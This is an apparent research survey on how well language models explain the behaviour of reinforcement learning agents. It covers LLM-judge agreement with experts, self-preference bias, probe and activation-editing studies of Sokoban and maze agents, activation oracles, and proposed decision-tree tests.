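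Experts rated each explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness and for fidelity. Soundness means that the explanation is right about the physics and about how the action helps the agent towards its goal. Fidelity means that it mentions the inputs with the highest attributions. An unsound explanation automatically got 0 for fidelity, which may be why the two scores were nearly always close.

The researchers compared three ways of producing the explanations, including chain-of-thought prompting and fine-tuning. In chain-of-thought prompting, the language model works through the question step by step and gives one answer. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained a model on 500 examples per game, which OpenAI's o1-preview wrote and they checked.

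The other method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore promising moves. Here the tree consists of explanations. The search starts from one explanation, has a language model criticise it, rewrites it in response and scores the new version. It then chooses which version to improve next by the formula

U = Q + c √(ln N ÷ v)

where Q reflects the scores a version has received, v is how often the search has visited it, N is how often the search has visited its parent, and c sets how much weight rarely visited versions get. After four rounds, the version with the highest Q is the final answer. Each round takes four calls to a language model, so the search needs 16 calls where ordinary prompting needs one.

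The average soundness scores for Lunar Lander were:

| Language model | Chain of thought | Tree search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.57 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

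The two models built for step-by-step reasoning already scored well without search or fine-tuning. Among the others, GPT-4o improved most with search, and fine-tuning moved the smallest model from the worst score to one of the best. The smallest model also reached 2.00 through search when DeepSeek R1 was both critic and scorer, though much of that result was due to R1. Scores were higher in CartPole, as expected for a simpler game.

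A soundness of 2.00 means a language model can describe the physics of a lander when the prompt explains it. The fidelity scores are little more informative about the agent, because the prompt also included the attributions, and a model could score well by repeating the top ones. The scores also don't measure whether the attributions described the network accurately.

The search is also biased towards fluent answers. Its scorer gives up to 2 points each for soundness, fidelity and fluency, so a third of the maximum is for style. Only correct answers receive these extra points, but among correct answers the search will favour the more fluent one, whether or not it is more complete.

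### How well the judges matched the experts

Belouadah and colleagues then tested whether language models could replace the experts. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each rate 198 Lunar Lander explanations, and used the majority score. If all three scores differed, they used the highest, which raised the final scores slightly.

The panel gave the same soundness score as the experts in 76.3% of cases. The experts gave 148 of the 198 explanations full marks, so a judge that gave full marks to everything would have agreed with them almost as often, in 74.7% of cases. For fidelity, the panel agreed with the experts in 72.2% of cases, and a judge that always gave full marks would have agreed in 70.7%.

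The panel was better than that lazy judge because it caught some errors. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity. The panel's average scores ranked the language models in roughly the same order as the experts' scores, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.77. The abstract gives 0.77 for kappa and 0.88 for the rank correlation, which match neither pair of results. Such a panel could be useful for comparing methods on average, but it is much less reliable for judging a single explanation. It recognised about two thirds of the unsound explanations and gave full marks to more than 18% of them.

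Belouadah and colleagues added explanations with inserted errors, and the panel then recognised 76 of 95 unsound explanations, or 80%. The researchers suggest that a more balanced set reveals the judges' real ability. But the share of errors a judge catches doesn't depend on how many good explanations are in the set. If the panel's verdicts on the original 38 unsound explanations stayed the same, it caught about 51 of the 57 new ones, so the inserted errors were probably just easier to spot than the natural ones.

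The panel did worst on partly correct explanations, giving only 1 of 12 the right soundness score. Some of these combined one specific, accurate statement with vague ones, such as that the action "stabilizes rotation", with no explanation of how. The experts gave them a 1 and the panel gave them a 2, which Belouadah and colleagues call a "fluent partial correctness bias". To test this, they removed the accurate statements, kept the vague ones, and corrected wording that had confused the judges. The panel then gave 85% of the edited explanations a 1 and the rest a 2.

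The test supports their account, but it doesn't separate the effect of fluency from that of partial correctness, because the edit removed true content. A cleaner test would change only the style. In any case, real explanations of agents often resemble the ones the panel misjudged. They describe the scene accurately but give a vague reason or none.

### Judges that favour their own text

Language models also tend to rate their own answers too highly, a bias known as self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because a judge that gives its own answer 8 out of 10 and another model's answer 6 may simply have written the better answer. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns against inferring bias from such scores without an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings. In its own data, most scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, so the judges gave high scores to other models' answers as well as their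 own.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures how much a judge favours itself by subtracting a reference score from the judge's score for its own answer. If the judge gives its answer 8 and the reference score is 7, it has favoured itself by 1 point. With numerical scores, however, a judge that adds a point to every answer would get the same result, so the measure also has to correct for general generosity.

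*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how language models rank their own and each other's answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even after allowing for how generous each judge was and for the order of the answers. Hiding which model had written each answer changed the effect by only about 8%, so this precaution does very little.

One proposed cause of self-preference is that judges favour familiar text, meaning text they could easily have predicted. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how judges treated their own and other models' outputs at similar levels of familiarity. For the most familiar quarter of outputs, the self-preference ratio (where 1 means no self-preference) was 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on health questions. Familiarity therefore can't fully explain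 self-preference on the programming tasks, while little self-preference remained on the health questions. Self-preference also grew with output length on both sets, which matters here because explanations of agents can be long.

None of these figures comes from explanations of agents, and the gap between 1.48 and 1.03 shows how much the size of the bias depends on the task. The harm it can do also depends on the study's design. When GPT-4o ranked explanations for Zhang and colleagues, the three competing explanations always came from the same language model, so a bias towards that model's style would not favour the path-based explanation. The risk is greater when the judge also generated some of the competing explanations, as GPT-5 did in the study that hid the name of Lunar Lander.

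Agreement within a family of models is not always a sign of bias. Belouadah and colleagues found that judges sometimes rejected correct explanations over word choice, for example by treating "corrects its right tilt" as the opposite of "counteracts the right tilt". This problem largely disappeared when the judge and the writer came from the same company, so the related judge was both more lenient and more accurate. Researchers need an outside standard to tell whether a related judge is lenient because it is biased or because it is more accurate.

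### Which kind of correctness each rating measures

| Rating | What the rater can compare the explanation with | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Which explanation people prefer | Their own expectations and a few moves | Plausibility |
| People's marks for false facts | The map of the game | Environmental correctness, as far as people notice errors |
| People's predictions after reading | The agent's actual next move | Behavioural fidelity |
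| Experts' agreement with a summary | Two minutes of video | Behavioural fidelity in the situations shown, otherwise plausibility |
| A judge's ranking with an answer key | Facts about the game and the script | Environmental correctness and, for scripted agents, the true strategy |
| Soundness | The rules of the environment | Environmental correctness |
| Fidelity to attributions | Another tool's analysis of the network | Computational faithfulness, but only if that analysis is right |

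A language model can replace the person in any of these rows, but that doesn't change what the rating can measure. The model may judge well if it has an answer key, but if it sees only the explanation and a few moves, it is rating plausibility, as a person would be.

For a trained network, only the attributions concern the network's computation, and the raters in that study assumed they were correct. Someone has to find out what the network computes before anyone can rate an explanation's computational faithfulness.

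## Comparing explanations with the computation inside the policy

To check whether an explanation is faithful to the policy's computation, researchers need a description of that computation. If the policy is a readable rule, such as a decision tree, the rule is the description. If it is a neural network, researchers have to work out which internal quantities its choices depend on, then confirm this by changing those quantities and checking that the action changes as predicted.

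A brief search found no study that graded a language model's explanations of a reinforcement learning agent against such a confirmed mechanism, which is weak evidence that none exists. Some studies come close. Zhang and colleagues' search-and-rescue scripts were readable, but the expert did not grade explanations against the conditions that the script tested before each move. Belouadah and colleagues used attributions that nobody had confirmed. *Why2Speak* uses probes to decode the type of reason represented in a language model's activations and compares it with the type stated in the model's explanation, but the model is explaining its own behaviour.

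Researchers do know enough about a few trained agents to write at least part of an answer key.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban well without being given a model of the game for looking ahead. Its network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board, and it updates these activations three times before each move.

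Bush and colleagues read these activations with linear probes. A probe is a small classifier, trained separately from the agent, that tries to decode one piece of information from the activations. Theirs predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off a given square: up, down, left, right or never. For each of these five answers k, the probe multiplies the square's 32 activations g by a list of 32 weights and adds up the results:

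scoreₖ = wₖ · g

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. It has only 160 weights, so it can hardly solve the puzzle by itself, and probes trained on the board instead of the activations did far worse. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for all the squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

A probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues edited the activations. Adding wₖ to a square's activations raises the probe's score for answer k, and if the network uses the same information, its behaviour should change to match. They built 400 levels, each with a short and a long route. In 200 the agent could walk either route, and in the other 200 it could push a box along either. The agent normally chose the short route. They added the "never"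 weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

After the edits, the agent solved the walking levels by the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer, and the box levels in 56.2% to 80.6%. Random edits of similar size also worked in about 30% of the walking levels on average. The contrast was clearest in the box levels at the last layer, where the edits worked in 80.6% of cases and random edits in 4.1%.

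Suppose the agent pushes a box to the right, towards the nearest target, and a language model explains that it is taking the box to that target. The explanation fits the move, but the push could also be the start of a detour to another target. The decoded plan can show which target the agent intends before it makes the remaining moves. It can also show plans that the agent dropped. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, the decoded route for a box switches from one target to another, and a log of moves would not show the abandoned route.

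### Information that the network may not use

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own network of the same design and tested it on harder levels. They compared how well probes could predict a feature with how often editing that feature changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The prediction column gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

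| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where each box will go | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Where the agent will go | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box it will push next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For the best case, they tried all the other directions for a box and counted a success if any of them worked without leaving the box obviously stuck.

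A probe can predict the next box fairly well, but editing the agent's activations to change that prediction rarely affects what the agent does. If a language model explained a step by naming the next box, a grader using the probe could mark the explanation correct even if that box played no part in the agent's choice. Probe predictions are therefore a poor standard for grading explanations unless edits confirm them. A failed edit doesn't prove that the agent ignores the next box, because the probe may have identified the wrong activations.

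The 2024 study also offers an explanation for why the agent sometimes walks in a loop early in a level, returning to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the loops give the network more time to compute. The decoded plan was worse at the start of a loop than at matching moments in other games (51.1% against 68.1%), and it improved faster during loops, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60. Without this evidence, "it was lost" or "it made a mistake" would sound reasonable, because the agent loses 0.1 points with every step.

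The researchers then showed the network the starting board for six extra steps before letting it move, and about 75% of the early loops disappeared. When they replaced loops with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed its original moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels. A few loops may still be accidents, but the evidence from inside the network supports the explanation that the agent circled while its plan was improving, rather than that it was lost. Someone watching the game would have little reason to prefer that explanation.

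### Whether the agent prefers shorter routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that they could read the same network's plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each with one activation per square. In 59 of them, the activations trace planned paths. A "box right" channel, for example, is strongly active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

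Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Direct edits to the channels for the agent's own movement succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on the earlier probe. The probe's low success rate was therefore partly due to the method.

The weights show how the network builds a plan. It extends paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A wall produces negative activations that spread back along a path and erase it. If a box has two possible routes, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

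The agent studied by Taufeeque and colleagues usually takes the shorter of two routes, but its network appears to select whichever route connects first, or more strongly if both connect together. Shorter routes normally win because they take fewer extensions to complete. The researchers built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and set the starting activations so that each route was two squares short of complete. The agent took the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it took the short route. Someone who had watched the agent's usual behaviour would accept the explanation "it took this route because it was shorter", even though the network does not appear to compare the routes' total lengths.

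In ordinary levels, the explanation "because it was shorter" is true of the board and predicts the agent's moves well, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that the network compares path lengths. The evidence that the network doesn't compare them comes from one hand-made level, although the way the weights extend paths also suggests this.

### The cheese in the maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was in the top right 5×5 area of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. Mini and colleagues used three measures of distance to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese, and were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for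 always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese improved the prediction even after they controlled for the number of steps.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 in which the active spot followed the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze and looked at the agent's most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels mostly carry the cheese's position but also some other information. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze, as if the cheese were there.

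When an agent turns left towards the cheese at a fork, the explanation "it turned left to get the cheese" fits its behaviour. The experiments show that the network represents the cheese's position and that this representation can affect the turn. They don't show that it affected this particular turn, because replacing the activations left the move unchanged in most mazes. To find out whether it did, one would have to repeat the edit in that maze.

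Even then, the explanation could be true if the agent's behaviour did not change. Moving the cheese steered the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese. A grader who treated the 11 channels as the complete mechanism would sometimes reject a true explanation.

### Language models that read activations

People found all these mechanisms, but a language model could in principle do some of this work if it received the activations. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain single neurons in a smaller language model, GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages of text along with the neuron's activation on each word fragment and described what the neuron responded to. To score the description, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on other text and compared the predictions with the real activations. A good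 score means that the description predicts when the neuron is active, but the score doesn't measure whether it explains how the network uses the neuron.

Newer methods give the explainer the activations directly instead of writing them out as text. An activation oracle is a language model further trained to take another model's activations into its own layers and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which introduced the method, used about a million training examples and applied each oracle only to the language model it came from or to further-trained versions of that model. An oracle for a Sokoban agent could not build on a shared origin with the agent, and no published oracle for a non-language policy was found.

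Oracles are also hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers from that text alone. Its answer may then be correct without revealing anything about the model's processing. An oracle for a game could similarly reconstruct the board and guess a sensible reason for the move.

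The answers also do not show how certain the oracle is, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). The paper cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too general to check.

### MIND and the robot arm

The closest published case to the missing study concerns robots. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, present MIND, a system that explains why a robot arm failed at a task. It works as follows:

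1. Split the policy's activations into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at any moment. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to do this.
2. Name a feature after a recorded fact, such as "the gripper will close next", if the fact is nearly always true when the feature is active. Keep the name only if it also holds in new episodes.
3. During a task, compare the named features with their usual pattern in successful attempts, and raise an alarm if they differ too much.
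4. Give a language model a written record of the named features, and have it write a short diagnosis.

If the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, a video can't show whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. MIND reports an early decision to close if the feature for closing was active while the feature for "gripper near the bowl" was not.

With the robot policy OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about the grasp, the motion and similar details agreed with the record. Since the record was in the prompt, this measures how accurately the model reported its contents. The model named the right type of failure, as judged by the simulator, in only 15 of 48 cases. A simple mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well, which suggests that the record lacked the information needed to identify the type of failure.

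The record of a policy's internal computation is also an imperfect standard for checking explanations, because a feature's name does not always match its effect. In OpenVLA, holding a feature at a high value moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In another policy, π0.5, the feature named for movement along +x instead reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, but an explanation that relied on the name alone would get the direction of the effect wrong.

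Inactive features are harder to interpret than active ones. A feature can be named after a fact because it is active only when that fact is true, yet still often be inactive when the fact is true. MIND instructs the language model to report an inactive feature as something the policy "did not represent". That is too strong, because the policy may represent the fact in some other way.

These policies take a camera image and a written instruction as input, and OpenVLA uses a language model to produce its actions. Ahmed and colleagues don't present the policies as reinforcement learning agents, so it remains untested whether a language model can explain the internal computation of such an agent.

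### A test with a readable agent

A decision tree could provide the first test. Zhang and colleagues use a tree as a stand-in for the agent, but here the tree would be the agent, so its tests would be the whole computation:

1. Train a tree to play a game, and let it choose the moves.
2. Record each state, the action and the features that the tree tested on the way to it.
3. Give a language model the rules of the game and a log of states and actions, but not the tree.
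4. Ask it to explain a move and then list the features that it thinks led to the move.
5. Have a program compare this list with the features that the tree tested.

Two numbers describe the match:

precision = features both cited and used ÷ features cited

recall = features both cited and used ÷ features used

Suppose the tree moves Pac-Man south after testing four features: food to the south, food to the west, a wall to the east and a ghost to the south. The language model cites three: food to the south, a ghost to the south and whether the ghosts are frightened. The tree tested two of the three features the model cited, so precision is 2/3. The model cited two of the four features the tree tested, so recall is 1/2.

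Whether these are good scores depends on what other answers would get. If the game has ten features in all:

| Features cited | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The three in the example | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Three chosen at random, on average | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Only food to the south | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| All ten | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Three features chosen at random would include at least two of the right ones a third of the time, so the test needs many moves. It also needs to compare the same language model's scores with and without the log. If the log doesn't improve the scores, the model is probably relying on knowledge of what usually matters in the game.

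The example counts every feature that the tree tested, but some tests don't affect the action. For instance, Pac-Man might have gone south whether or not there was food to the west. Excluding that feature would leave three and raise recall to 2/3. It would be sensible to report recall both with and without such features. The grader should also require the explanation to give the right value for each feature it names. "There was a ghost to the south" names the right feature but is wrong if the tree's test detected no ghost there.

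The most useful trees would come in pairs that make the same moves in every logged state but test different features. Both trees would produce the same log, so the underdetermination argument applies and no explainer could reliably get full marks on both. Letting the explainer run the trees in states it chooses would show how much that access helps. Putting the path in the prompt should bring the scores close to 1, and any shortfall would mean the explainer had failed to report the path accurately.

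### The same test on a network

The Sokoban network could provide the next test because edits have confirmed parts of its mechanism. For an explainer that reads activations, the test could use a level with two routes:

1. Record the activations when the agent plans the short route, and ask the explainer which route it will take.
2. Edit the plan as Bush and colleagues did, and check that the agent now takes the long route.
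3. Give the explainer the edited activations, and ask again.

Because the board is the same both times, an explainer that reconstructs the board and guesses would name the short route twice. An explainer that reads the policy's plan should change its answer.

Researchers could use the level with the 13-square and 7-square routes to test whether an explainer gives the right reason for a route as well as the right route. When the agent takes the 13-square route, "because it was shorter" is false, and an explainer that can read the mechanism should mention that the longer route connected more strongly. Researchers couldn't tell these two reasons apart on ordinary levels.

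Precision and recall need care because the list of what the network uses is incomplete. Suppose an explanation cites five quantities, and edits have shown that two affect the move and one doesn't, while the other two are untested. Precision is 2/3 over the three tested quantities, and the untested two should be counted separately. Recall covers only the known part of the mechanism, so it can be higher than recall over the whole mechanism would be. The quantity whose edit had no effect may also deserve another test, as the agent-movement channels did.

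### Whether a readable agent is typical

Trees may be too easy a test, because each split uses a single named feature, whereas a network can combine many quantities that have no names. A high score on trees would therefore be weak evidence that an explainer can handle networks. A low score would be more informative, since an explainer that can't identify four named features will probably not do better with a network. It might, though, because a tree's arbitrary cut-offs may be harder to guess than a network's more gradual responses.

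The networks that researchers understand are also unusual. The Sokoban network keeps separate activations for each square, so a plan inside it looks like a path on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other designs and games may lead to different algorithms. In the network they studied most closely, they left 21 of the 96 channels unlabelled and could not identify why moving the agent by one square can change the plan. But they found the same main structures in four other networks trained from different random starts. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network of a different design and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man.

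### Several true descriptions

Another objection is that one computation can have several true descriptions. "It pushed the box right to get it to the target", "it followed the route that connected first" and "the box-right activation was the strongest on that square" could all be true of the same push. A grader who accepted only explanations that name channels would wrongly fail the first two.

One solution is to grade each explanation by making the edits it implies and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected. If the agent pushed the box right to get it to a target, erasing the network's representation of that target should change its plan. If it followed the first route to connect, delaying that connection should change its choice. Both explanations can pass. "Because it was shorter" passes if it means only that short routes tend to connect first, but fails if it means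 that the network compares lengths. The explainer should therefore have to specify the intended meaning before anyone runs the edit.

This would not resolve every disagreement, because the dispute is partly about how much comparison a process needs before it counts as a search, and no edit can settle that. Bush and colleagues describe the agent's method as resembling a search from both ends. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search, because they found no sign that it held several plans at once and compared their values. Their 2025 study, however, describes it as searching from both ends.

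Edits to the network can show whether it holds two routes at once. In a level with two equally good routes, the 2025 study found both in the activations until one suppressed the other, and removing the connections responsible for the suppression left both active. Nobody could have confirmed the claim "It considered both routes" in this way in 2024, and a grader using the 2024 results might have marked it wrong.
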